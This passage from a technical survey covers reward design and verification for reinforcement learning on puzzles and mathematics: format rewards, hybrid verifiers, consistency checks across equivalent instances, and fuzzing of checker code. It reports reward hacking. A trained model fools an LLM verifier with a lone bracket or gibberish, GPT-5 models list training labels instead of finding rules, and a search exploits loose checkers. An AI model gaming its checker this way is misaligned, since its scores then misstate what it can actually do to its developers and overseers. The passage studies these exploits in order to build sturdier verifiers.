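Stojanovski and colleagues' training configuration for Reasoning Gym combines an accuracy reward of 1.0 with a format reward of 0.2. Even this small format reward can have a large effect, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If all four responses to a prompt are wrong and only one follows the template, the rewards are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are then 1.73 for the response that follows the template and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as if that response were the only correct one. On hard instances, where whole groups are often wrong, the model may learn only the format.

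This is usually temporary. Once all responses follow the template, they get the same bonus, and subtracting the group mean cancels it. The danger is greater when following the format competes with solving the problem.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) encountered such a conflict in *QuarkMedSearch*, where they trained an agent to answer medical questions by searching the web. The questions required long investigations. An existing agent made an average of 27 searches and page visits per question on a sample of those it could answer. The trained agent could earn format credit by rushing to an answer before it ran out of space, even if the answer was wrong. If it searched longer, it might find the right answer, but it risked earning nothing.

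When responses earned format credit regardless of correctness, the format score rose steadily while correctness went up and down with no clear trend, even though format made up only a small part of the total reward. Both scores improved under a revised rule that gave nothing for a wrong answer, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 1 for a correct answer in the right format.

This is direct evidence for making format credit conditional on a correct answer, although it comes from a search agent that had already learned the basic format in supervised training. Puzzles with long solutions could create the same conflict, because a model running out of tokens can get the bonus by guessing. A program that reads only answer tags couldn't award the 0.8, which requires finding a correct answer in a badly formatted response. Lin and colleagues used a language model for this.

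### When strict rules hurt

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for training base models on school and competition mathematics. One depended only on correctness, and the other also gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by not putting the final answer in a LaTeX box. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

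The penalty can reverse the training signal within a group. Suppose one response is correct but unboxed and the other three are wrong but boxed. The rewards are −1, 0, 0 and 0, so the correct response gets an advantage of −1.73 and each wrong one gets 0.58. Training then makes the only correct response less likely. With a reward for correctness alone, that response would get an advantage of 1.73 if the extraction rule could read an unboxed answer.

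Without the penalty, Llama's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0, and the other nine models improved too. Zeng, Huang and colleagues also used simpler prompts for Llama and several other weak models, because complicated prompts often made training unstable.

An alternative is to teach the format beforehand by fine-tuning the model on worked examples. The same researchers tried fine-tuning a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 15,000 short solutions before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model started with higher accuracy than the untuned one but peaked lower, and 500 steps of fine-tuning limited it more than 100 did. The short solutions may have taught the model to reason too briefly, so examples with longer reasoning might limit it less.

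A simpler aid is to end the prompt with the opening thinking tag, so that the model starts inside the template. Xie and colleagues report that this made the format much easier for base models to follow. Hu and colleagues' prompt also ends with the tag.

### Base model, timing and the order of rewards

The table shows the total reward each rule gives in four cases. For Xie and colleagues' rule, it assumes that an answer counts as missing if the format check fails. For Lu and colleagues' rule, it uses a template with tags and assumes that a response includes either all of them or none.

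| Reward rule | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | Wrong, right format | Wrong, wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, final rule | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lu and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zeng, Huang and colleagues, with penalty | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Xie and colleagues | 3 | −3 | −0.5 | −3 |

The two middle columns matter most for a model that can't yet both solve the problem and follow the format. Lin and colleagues' rule scores a correct answer in the wrong format higher than a wrong answer in the right format. The rules from Hu and colleagues and from Lu and colleagues score the two cases equally. The other two rules score the wrong answer in the right format higher.

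If a model rarely breaks the template, few correct answers arrive in the wrong format, so the middle columns make little difference. This probably explains why a harsh rule worked for Xie and colleagues, who started from a Qwen model that already followed instructions. They had also tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it kept writing Python code blocks that conflicted with the template, and penalties didn't fully stop it. A rule that works well for one model can therefore work poorly for another, even one from the same family.

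The starting model also helps explain why Hu and colleagues needed no format reward. With their prompt, even the base Qwen models were likely to follow the template before training, and rewarding correct answers between the tags quickly made them follow it more often. Their 32-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek's R1-Zero version of the same base model on three benchmarks with a tenth as many training steps, but the two projects used different algorithms, so this result is weak evidence about format rewards.

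A model can exploit even a simple 0-or-1 reward if the checker accepts wrong answers, as in Egashira and colleagues' "python" experiment. Hu and colleagues' further claim that a minimal reward leaves no room for reward hacking is therefore too strong.

The late decline of Qwen-2.5-7B under the *SimpleRL-Zoo* penalty is harder to explain. The model followed the format at the start, so an inability to learn the template doesn't explain the decline. Xie and colleagues trained a similar model for 3,600 steps with a larger penalty and still got large gains, but they used a different algorithm and trained on puzzles instead of mathematics. They leave open whether looser formatting would work better.

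Before training, a designer can sample responses and count how often the model follows the template and how often correct answers break it. If correct answers often break the template, simplifying the prompt or widening the extraction rule is safer than adding a penalty. If they rarely do, strict extraction has little downside, and a separate format reward is probably unnecessary. If the designer still wants one, giving it only for correct answers avoids rewarding well-formatted guesses.

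During training, a format that is too loose can look much like one that is too strict. Tang and colleagues' loose template and the penalty on Llama both made responses grow rapidly without improving results. To tell the two problems apart, it helps to track how many responses contain an extractable answer and how many hit the length limit, and to read a sample from each group. Garbled text after a readable answer suggests that the format is too loose, while sensible solutions that fail extraction suggest that it is too strict.

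### A second verifier for rejected answers

Strict parsing rejects some correct answers. One remedy is a hybrid verifier, which applies rules first and uses a language model to judge only the responses that the rules reject.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, measured how often rule-based verifiers reject correct answers. They collected 8,000 responses to mathematics problems and used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard, after checking 200 of those judgments against human ones. Answers the rules accepted were correct more than 99% of the time, but the rules rejected an average of 14% of correct answers. An answer of "180 minutes" might fail because the reference is "3 hours". Rejections were more common on harder datasets and for stronger models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

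They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the rules alone and with a hybrid verifier whose second stage was a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The average score on six benchmarks was 55.1 with the rules alone and 58.3 with the hybrid. Those benchmarks also used rule-based marking, which can reject correct answers. When GPT-4o marked the answers instead, the averages were 58.4 and 60.4, which reduced the gain from 3.2 points to 2.0. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of its run.

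Improving the second verifier made training worse. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model to judge answers more accurately. Among responses that the rules had rejected, it then recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 training iterations, the Qwen model had learned to fool it with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The training reward jumped, but the reward based on GPT-4o's judgments did not, and accuracy collapsed. Training with the original small model did not collapse, even though that model was a less accurate judge.

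A strict output format could have prevented the single-character trick. If the answer should be a number, the program can reject a lone bracket without running the second verifier, which is needed only for answers that could plausibly be correct.

The extra computation depends on how many responses the rules reject. Suppose the rules recognise 86% of correct answers and accept no wrong ones. When the trained model is right 20% of the time, the second verifier has to judge 83% of all responses. When the model is right 80% of the time, that falls to 31%. The workload is therefore heaviest early in training, when nearly all the rejected responses are wrong. Huang and colleagues considered only verifiers with up to 7 billion parameters, because they judged larger ones impractical for training. They describe the overhead of their hybrid as acceptable.

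The second verifier can also introduce false positives. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are correct, and the rules accept 172 of those 200. If the second verifier recovers half of the other 28 but also accepts 1% of the 800 wrong responses, it adds 14 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. This could do more harm than good, since false positives that a model can exploit tend to do more damage than false negatives.

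Generated puzzles need a second verifier less, because the designer chooses the form of the answer. A whole number or a row of digits can be written in few equivalent ways, and a short parser can handle stray spaces and leading zeros. Before training, the designer can still use a language model to look for correct answers in a sample of rejected responses, then add any missing rules to the parser. Leaving the second verifier out of training saves computation and gives the model one less verifier to exploit.

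## Consistency across equivalent instances

A model can give a correct, well-formatted answer to one version of a problem and fail another version that differs only in the names. Comparing the results can expose lucky guesses and shortcuts that checking a single answer would miss.

The comparison relies on a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the correct answers to two instances must be related, whatever those answers are. If x is an instance, x′ a changed version of it and a(x) the correct answer to x, the relation has the form

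if R(x, x′), then S(a(x), a(x′))

R describes the change to the instance and S describes what must then be true of the answers.

| Change to the instance | Example | What must happen to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rename objects | Zoey becomes Ana | Same answer, with Ana in place of Zoey |
| Reorder clues | Oliver's statement comes first | No change |
| Apply a symmetry | Swap the top two rows of a Sudoku | The same two rows swap in the solution |
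| Scale numbers | Twice as many of each animal | Twice as many legs |
| Negate the question | "Is the graph disconnected?" | "Yes" and "no" change places |

Some of these relations hold only under certain conditions. Doubling the distance of a taxi ride doesn't double the fare if there is a fixed charge. If a logic puzzle allows the answer "uncertain", negating the statement swaps "true" and "false" but leaves "uncertain" unchanged.

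If two of a model's answers break a relation that must hold between them, at least one is wrong, even if the correct answer is unknown. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this to test six language models on logic problems. One change replaces "All birds can fly" with the equivalent "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". A companion paper on the software, also called *LGMT* (2026), lists 20 such relations. Ten rewrite a formula, two rename symbols, five restructure the premises and three rewrite the conclusion. Across 3,091 pairs of problems, the models were especially sensitive to renamed symbols and rewritten conclusions. In one example, a model correctly answered "unknown" but switched to "no" when one premise was reworded, so its first answer was probably luck.

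Generated puzzles already have reference answers, so developers mostly use relations between instances for other purposes. They can give a model both versions of a puzzle and compare its answers, or reward it only when it solves every version. If the answer is a rule or program that applies to more than one instance, they can also ask the model once and test its answer on a transformed instance.

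### Renaming the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) used the last method to detect the label-listing shortcut mentioned earlier. The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a set of 1,000 logic problems at 20 levels of difficulty. Each problem describes trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logic rule that explains the labels.

In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good answer is the rule "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so the checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the problem and tests whether it gives the right labels, rather than comparing it with a stored rule.

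A model can pass this test without finding a rule if it repeats each train's label from the question, as in "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound".

Helff and colleagues call the remedy isomorphic perturbation testing. The checker copies the problem and renames the trains and cars, so that train0 and train1 become t1 and t2, but keeps colours and other attributes the same. It then applies the model's original answer to the copy, which the model never sees. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it doesn't include t1 or t2. An answer that passes on the original problem but fails on the copy counts as a shortcut.

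Some shortcuts explicitly listed the eastbound trains. Others looked more like rules, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or … or car10_1", but each name belongs to one particular car, so renaming the cars exposes these shortcuts as well.

Helff and colleagues report 40 shortcuts across all models in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. GPT-5-nano accounts for 368 shortcuts, nearly three quarters of the total, but GPT-5-mini also took far more on harder problems. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. (The paper's detailed counts differ from some of these totals by one.)

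On the 250 hardest problems, levels 16 to 20, the shortcuts would have changed the ranking. The last column adds the two before it.

| Model | Found a real rule | Took a shortcut | Score without the renaming check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

Without the check, the weakest of the three models would have come first.

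Helff and colleagues suggest that models may spend extra reasoning on finding ways to exploit the checker. But extra effort also produced more real solutions. GPT-5-mini properly solved 8% of the hardest problems at low effort and 44% at high effort.

None of the eight models classed as trained without RLVR took any shortcuts. This is consistent with RLVR teaching models to take shortcuts, but two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR took none either. The classification is also partly presumed, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models.

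Helff and colleagues found stronger evidence in a training experiment. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice, for about 500 steps each time, and changed only the check. One run used the original check, and the other used the check on renamed problems. They recorded scores from both checks in both runs, on a scale up to 10.

With the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept climbing while the score on renamed problems levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero throughout. This is direct evidence that the renaming check changes what a model learns, but it comes from one pair of runs. A small gap also shows only that the model didn't learn to list names, not that it learned to find more rules.

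### What renaming misses

Helff and colleagues tested only one benchmark, and their check catches only answers that depend on names. A model could still list the eastbound trains by describing each one, as in "a train is eastbound if it has a red car with three circles, or a long blue car with no roof, or …". This answer contains no names, so it passes on the copy too. To catch it, the generator could create new trains, label them with the rule it used for the problem, and test the model's answer on them. But several sensible rules may fit the original trains and disagree about the new ones, in which case the checker would reject a reasonable answer.

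Giving the trains fresh random names avoids two problems. If the checker only shuffled the existing names among ten trains, five of them eastbound, an answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name would still pass once in 252 shuffles on average. If the checker always used t1, t2 and so on, a model could in principle learn to list those names too.

For this task, a developer could also ban train and car names from the answer, which would catch both patterns that Helff and colleagues describe. But with renaming, the developer doesn't have to anticipate how a model might write a name into a rule.

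The method doesn't carry over to most puzzles. If the answer is a number or a completed grid, that answer applies to only one instance, so the developer has to ask the model again for each new instance.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Much of the interest in scoring models on variants goes back to *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The paper turns 100 school word problems from GSM8K into templates and fills each template 50 times with new names and numbers. It then tests 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems.

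Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing only the names. For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was more than one standard deviation from the average on the variants, usually above it. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models had seen the originals in training. They also took the results as support for the view that language models match patterns and don't reason formally.

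The variation between sets is about what chance would produce. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the variants. If each answer is right with that probability, independently of the others, the standard deviation of a score on 100 problems is

√(0.821 × 0.179 / 100) ≈ 3.8 points

The best and worst of 50 such scores should be about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 17 points, which is slightly more than the 15 observed. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* makes this argument in detail. It also tests each of the 25 models separately and finds that only three did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Taken together, the models show some decline, but the evidence is weak.

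Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models. Their analysis accounts for some templates being harder than others, which the earlier analysis couldn't do because it lacked results for individual questions. They found a statistically significant change for eight models, before correcting for the number of models tested.

Both critiques also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. In one template, the original problem has 62 toys, but the variants have between 100 and 500. ICLR Blogposts estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in this template right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges that include the original values. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the size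 of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of their eight models. The drop for one model, phi-2, also disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the arithmetic.

After these corrections, a few models, including Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, still did worse on the variants, with no obvious explanation except familiarity with the originals. Długosz and colleagues tested only small models from 2024 or earlier, so their results provide little evidence about current systems.

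A procedural generator largely avoids the problem of larger numbers. Its variants have no famous original to compare them with, so it can draw them all from the same distribution, which makes them equally hard on average.

### All or nothing

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) gives a model credit for a problem only if it solves every variant. The problems come from three American mathematics competitions and were turned into templates, with up to five variants of each. One problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, and the variants replace the 1s with other numbers. The strict score is the share of problems credited this way, and the loose score is the model's average accuracy over the variants.

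The table shows how far each score fell below accuracy on the original problems, averaged over the six 7-billion-parameter models tested. The drops are relative, so a fall from 60 to 30 counts as a 50% drop.

| Competition | Drop in strict score | Drop in loose score |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 47.9% | 15.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 58.8% | 16.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 72.9% | 14.3% |

Yao and colleagues put the larger figures in their abstract and conclude that some of these models rely on superficial heuristics. But most of each strict drop comes from the scoring rule. If a model solves each of k variants independently with probability p, it solves all k with probability pᵏ.

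| Chance of solving one variant | Chance of solving two | Chance of solving five |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% |

A model with 80% accuracy would therefore lose more than half its score even if the new numbers were no harder for it. The relative loss is larger when accuracy is lower, which is why the strict drops grow from the easiest competition to the hardest while the loose drops stay around 15%.

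A model's successes on variants of the same problem are usually not independent. A model that solves every variant of 80 out of 100 problems, and no variant of the other 20, has loose and strict scores of 80%. If it instead had an independent 80% chance of solving each variant, its loose score would be the same but its strict score would be 33%. Strict scores normally lie between these extremes. DAPO-Qwen-32B, for example, had a loose score of 85.7% on the AMC variants and a strict score of 69.8%, compared with the 46% that independent successes would give.

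Together, the strict and loose scores help show whether failures are concentrated in certain problems or spread over all of them. Yao and colleagues compare the strict score with average accuracy on the original questions. A fairer baseline would be to ask each original question five times and require five right answers, which would separate the effect of new numbers from the effect of having to succeed repeatedly.

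The larger models lost less accuracy on the variants. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 93.4% on the original AIME 2025 problems. On the variants, its loose score was 87.0% and its strict score was 76.7%. Some of the drop from 93.4% to 87.0% may come from the originals appearing in the training data, but changing the numbers can also make a competition problem harder.

In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked nine models whether each of 103 theorems was true, in the original wording and in about six equivalent ones. DeepSeek V3 answered 96.4% of the questions correctly and was right on every wording for 82% of theorems. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 86% and 50%. The difference in accuracy is enough to explain this gap in consistency. If errors were independent across six wordings, pᵏ would predict 80% and 40%. Across models, consistency was about nine points above this prediction.

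To remove the effect of accuracy, Thomas and Thomas counted only theorems that a model had answered correctly in the original wording. On the 43 theorems that every model got right, at least one rewording changed DeepSeek V3's answer for two and Claude Haiku 4.5's for 18. This difference is more convincing, but every theorem in the set is true, so a model that tends to say "true" will look consistent whether or not it understands the theorem. A set with a balance of true and false statements would be a better test.

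### Telling inconsistency from noise

With only two versions of each instance, a developer can compare the instances on which the results differ. If b is the number that the model solves only in the original version and c the number it solves only in the changed version, McNemar's test uses

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a model solves 14 puzzles only with the original names and 6 only with the new ones. McNemar's statistic is (14 − 6)²/(14 + 6) = 3.2, which is below the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the developer can't conclude that the original names are easier for the model.

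The test detects a difference in difficulty between the two versions, so it can miss inconsistency. If b and c were both 30, the statistic would be zero even though the model solved only one of the two versions of 60 puzzles. If the model's sampling is random, some of those results would differ even with the same names. Running the unchanged prompts twice shows how many, and only the excess is due to the new names.

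### When the versions are not equivalent

All of this assumes that the metamorphic relation holds. Programs can rename objects and reorder clues safely, but rewording by hand or with a language model often changes the meaning. Zhou, Li and colleagues give the example of replacing "car" with "vehicle" in "My car has four wheels". The original sentence implies that the speaker owns a car and the new one doesn't, so a model that changes its answer is right to do so. Their method changes the logical formula before translating it into English, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

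Thomas and Thomas found that 7 of the 15 GPT-4o rewordings they audited in one category of their own data were wrong. To find such errors, they looked for rewordings that most models failed even though the same models had answered the original correctly. They applied this test to MathCheck, an existing benchmark, and found four faulty rewordings in 129 groups. Removing those four moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The audit cost less than $10. The method resembles using several models as second solvers, so it can miss a faulty rewording if the models give the expected answer anyway.

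The most widely quoted result in *GSM-Symbolic* depends on a relation of this kind. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to math problems that seemed relevant but should not have affected the answer. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and even GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%.

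*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Across all 945, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original test. But GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses truly irrelevant. One rejected clause gave a second price for the same item, from last month's sale, and a careful reader might wonder which price to use. On the 117 questions whose clauses passed, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

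This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop for these models. It isn't conclusive about the 2024 results, because the clauses are new and the filter may have kept the ones that are easiest to ignore. A different judge model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, so the line between irrelevant and ambiguous clauses is unclear. The drop was still indistinguishable from zero on the clauses the second judge kept.

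Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 alterations to 25 well-known puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. Models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often because they repeated the familiar solution. Like the changed puzzles that Xie, Huang and colleagues used to measure memorization, these pairs test whether a model adjusts when the solution changes, rather than whether it stays consistent across equivalent versions of a problem.

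### Rewarding only complete groups

A developer could also use all-or-nothing scoring as a training reward. No published experiment appears to have tested this, so the case for it rests on arithmetic.

The benefit is clearest when a model guesses. Suppose it earns a reward only if it correctly answers both "Is the graph connected?" and "Is the graph disconnected?" A model that always says "yes" gets exactly one right, so it never earns the reward. A model that flips a coin for each question earns it a quarter of the time, compared with half the time on a single question.

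But a model can still earn the full reward with a shortcut that works equally well on every version. Renaming the points of a graph or reordering its edges doesn't change the number of edges, so a model that relies on the edge count will answer consistently. To catch this shortcut, the developer needs two graphs with the same number of edges but different answers. The same scoring rule works for these pairs, even though they are not equivalent instances. Any method that uses only features shared by the two graphs gives the same answer for both, so it gets one wrong and earns no reward. The edited pairs that Bottman and Oblomkov generated to balance their data would work for this.

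The drawback is that rewards become rare for a weak model. If each problem has three variants and the model solves a single variant 20% of the time, it solves all three in 0.8% of attempts. In groups of eight attempts at the whole set, only about 6% of groups would contain any reward. If each variant were rewarded separately, about 83% of groups of eight would contain both right and wrong responses.

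For a strong model, the effect is reversed. At 90% accuracy on each variant, 43% of ordinary groups of eight are entirely correct and so provide no training signal, compared with about 8% when a reward requires correct answers to all three variants. The rule therefore makes more sense late in training, when single instances have become too easy.

Requiring the model to solve every variant also creates false negatives, because a correct response gets no reward if the model fails another variant. With k variants and accuracy p on each, a correct response earns the reward with probability pᵏ⁻¹ and a wrong one never does, so J, the earlier measure of the training signal, equals pᵏ⁻¹. For three variants, J is 0.81 at 90% accuracy but 0.04 at 20%. The model can't avoid these errors by changing its style, so at high accuracy they should mostly slow training.

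### What each use costs

| Use of a relation | Responses needed per problem | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the generator's stored answers | 0 | Solving each variant |
| Re-check one answer on a renamed instance | 1 | A second run of the checker |
| Compare two versions | 2, or 3 with a repeat of the original | Making the variants |
| Score or reward k variants together | k | Making the variants |

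Re-checking an answer by running a short logic rule on a second copy of the problem adds very little compute to a training run. Each run by Helff and colleagues used 64 GPUs for about 48 hours, or about 3,000 GPU-hours. Scoring groups of equivalent instances takes much more compute than re-checking, because the model has to respond five times per problem for *VAR-MATH* and 50 times for *GSM-Symbolic*.

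A developer can keep the total number of responses fixed by using fewer distinct problems, but variants of one problem provide less information than unrelated problems do. If the results on two variants have a correlation of ρ, n responses to groups of k variants are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five variants per problem and a correlation of 0.5, 500 responses estimate accuracy about as precisely as 167 responses to unrelated problems. Error bars that ignore this will be too narrow. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* avoids the mistake by resampling whole templates instead of single questions. When the aim is only to measure accuracy, it is better to spend the same number of responses on more problems and leave the variants out.

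## Fuzzing and differential testing of checker code

A metamorphic relation can test the checker as well as the model. If two responses give the same answer in different forms, the checker should return the same verdict for both, and a developer can test this before training starts.

### Four properties of a Countdown checker

In a Countdown instance with the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 26, a valid response is an arithmetic expression that uses each number exactly once and equals 26, such as the reference answer, 3 × 7 + 5. A checker that only confirms that the expression equals the target and that every number in it is one of the three given would also accept 7 + 7 + 7 + 5, because it doesn't count how often each number appears.

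A unit test runs code on one chosen input and compares the result with the known correct one. The introductory example by Stojanovski and colleagues contains a unit test that gives the verifier the reference answer and expects a score of 1. The faulty Countdown checker would pass this test. A developer can learn more by testing four properties that should hold on every instance.

| Property | Test on this instance | What the faulty checker does |
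|---|---|---|
| The reference answer passes | 3 × 7 + 5 | Accepts it, correctly |
| A damaged reference fails | 3 × 7 + 5 + 5 − 5 | Accepts it, which exposes the bug |
| Harmless rewrites keep the verdict | (7 × 3) + 5, followed by a line break | Accepts it, correctly |
| No input crashes the checker | 5 ÷ (7 − 7) | Divides by zero and crashes |

Each damaged answer should break only one rule. The one in the table still equals 26, so it breaks only the rule about using each number once. An answer like 3 × 7 + 7 also misses the target, so the checker would reject it for that and the bug would stay hidden.

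A property-based test checks a property on many generated instances instead of one. When a test fails, Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, looks for a simpler input that fails in the same way. Here it might report an instance whose only number and target are both 1, with the wrongly accepted answer 1 + 1 − 1, which is much easier to debug than a failure with nine numbers.

Fuzzing feeds the checker large amounts of unusual input, such as empty strings, unclosed brackets and random characters. Nobody has worked out the right verdict for most of these, so a basic fuzzer only looks for crashes and time-outs. A checker that runs the response as Python code could hang on 9 to the power of 9 to the power of 9, which has hundreds of millions of digits. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing verifiers for the company's NeMo Gym library, warns against running model-written answers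 as Python code.

In differential testing, the developer runs a second checker on the same responses and inspects every disagreement. For example, if the first checker accepts 7 + 7 + 7 + 5, a second checker that compares the sorted numbers in the expression with the sorted given numbers will reject it, and inspecting that disagreement reveals the bug.

### Knowing the right verdict

To tell whether a checker judges a random response correctly, a developer seems to need a perfect checker, and having one would make the test unnecessary. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

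Developers can construct test cases by starting from an answer known to be correct and making an edit with a known effect. The edit determines the right verdict, so nobody has to judge the result. For example, adding "+ 7 − 7" to a valid solution of the instance above always breaks the rule about using each number once, while swapping the two sides of a multiplication keeps the solution valid.

The edit's effect on correctness has to be certain, though. Replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign usually makes an answer wrong, but 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. A test built on that edit would sometimes report a correct verdict as a checker error.

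Differential testing doesn't need the right verdict in advance, but a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which is about using coding agents to revive old software, describes one case where a majority vote would have wrongly overruled the reference and another where it would have correctly done so. In the first, four separately generated programs produced the same value, which differed from the reference. The generator had repaired a polygon with crossing edges before measuring its area, and the grading code had not. In the second, three language models produced identical logs that differed from the reference by one time step, and the reference turned out to contradict a worked example in the specification. Earlier checks had missed the error because they compared the reference program with answers that the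 same program had generated.

### Loose and strict checkers

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used differential testing on constructed responses. Ray wrote a deliberately loose checker and a strict one for each of three kinds of task: arithmetic answers, short Python programs, and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software). Ray ran both checkers in each pair on the same responses and repeated this with ten random seeds.

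For arithmetic, each seed gave 200 responses, of which 120 were wrong. The loose checker, which read the first number in the response, accepted 83.2% of the wrong responses on average, while the strict checker accepted none. The loose checker often accepted a wrong response because the right number appeared before the wrong final answer.

Ray then added the strict checker's rules one at a time. The table shows the results for arithmetic.

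| Checks in place | Wrong responses accepted, of 120 |
|---|---|
| Read the first number anywhere | 100 (83.3%) |
| Require a marker before the final answer | 28 (23.3%) |
| Also reject contradictory final answers | 28 (23.3%) |
| Also parse numbers tightly | 0 |

The contradiction check may look useless here only because it came second. Some of the constructed responses contained contradictory answers, and the marker rule may already have handled them. The sequence for Python programs has the same problem. Hidden tests reduced false positives to zero, so the next two steps, a function-name check and a time limit, had none left to remove. Dropping the time limit on this evidence could let a training run hang. Removing one check at a time from the complete checker would give a second estimate of what each contributes.

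The zero also depends on Ray's own rules for what counts as a correct response. Ray wrote the strict checker, the test cases and the labels, and describes the checker as a proxy for correctness, not a proof of it. In the main comparison, the tool-call and programming sets contained no correct responses, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored just as well on them.

Ray replayed 60 wrong and 40 correct arithmetic responses through math-verify, an open-source library for comparing mathematical answers. It accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the wrong ones. All 10 gave the right value in a sentence but lacked the marker that Ray's contract requires, so they might count as correct under a looser contract.

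A stricter checker based on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, accepted the same 40 correct responses and none of the wrong ones. It could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, while math-verify could parse 90. The 24 it couldn't parse were all wrong, so its narrower range of formats did no harm on this set, but it might on a set with more varied correct answers.

Ray also had two simple search algorithms choose response templates, using only a checker's reward as feedback. With the loose arithmetic checker, the average reward reached about 0.97, although the strict checker accepted only 15% to 17% of the chosen responses. When the strict checker supplied the reward, the two measures necessarily matched, because the same checker produced both.

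In 94 of 100 trials on arithmetic, a search found an exploit within two queries. The search drew from a fixed pool of templates that contained many exploits, so this figure is weak evidence of how fast a language model would find one. The experiments show that the method finds planted faults and that a simple search can exploit them, but Ray trained no language model, so they don't show how much a repair changes what a model learns.

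### Equivalent answers

Xin's audit in *Where the Verifier Fails* does not require a second checker. It starts from an earlier finding that a standard evaluation harness accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and it looks for the kinds of answers that cause such failures.

Xin took 4,990 reference answers, about 3,000 of them from published mathematics datasets, and applied 43 edits. Some edits preserve the meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal, so rejecting the edited answer is a false negative by construction. Others change the meaning, so accepting the edited answer is a false positive. For a third group, which includes adding a unit, the correct verdict depends on the contract, and Xin did not count those results as errors. Testing four open-source verifiers this way produced 307,420 verdicts.

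The table shows the results for edits that preserve the meaning.

| Verifier | Accepted, claimed formats only | Returned a verdict | Accepted, all 31,266 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison after clean-up, in the style of DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 100% | 87% |
| Text, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn, using SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87% |
| math-verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 80% |
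| math-verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 42% |

Xin scored each verifier only on the formats it is supposed to handle, so the first two columns cover between 22,953 and 31,266 pairs, depending on the verifier. The range from 53.8% to 95.2% is therefore not a spread on identical inputs, although the paper describes it as one. The last column shows acceptance rates recalculated from the paper's counts, with all pairs included for every verifier. On this measure, the string comparison no longer has the highest rate, and the gap between best and worst grows from 41 points to about 46.

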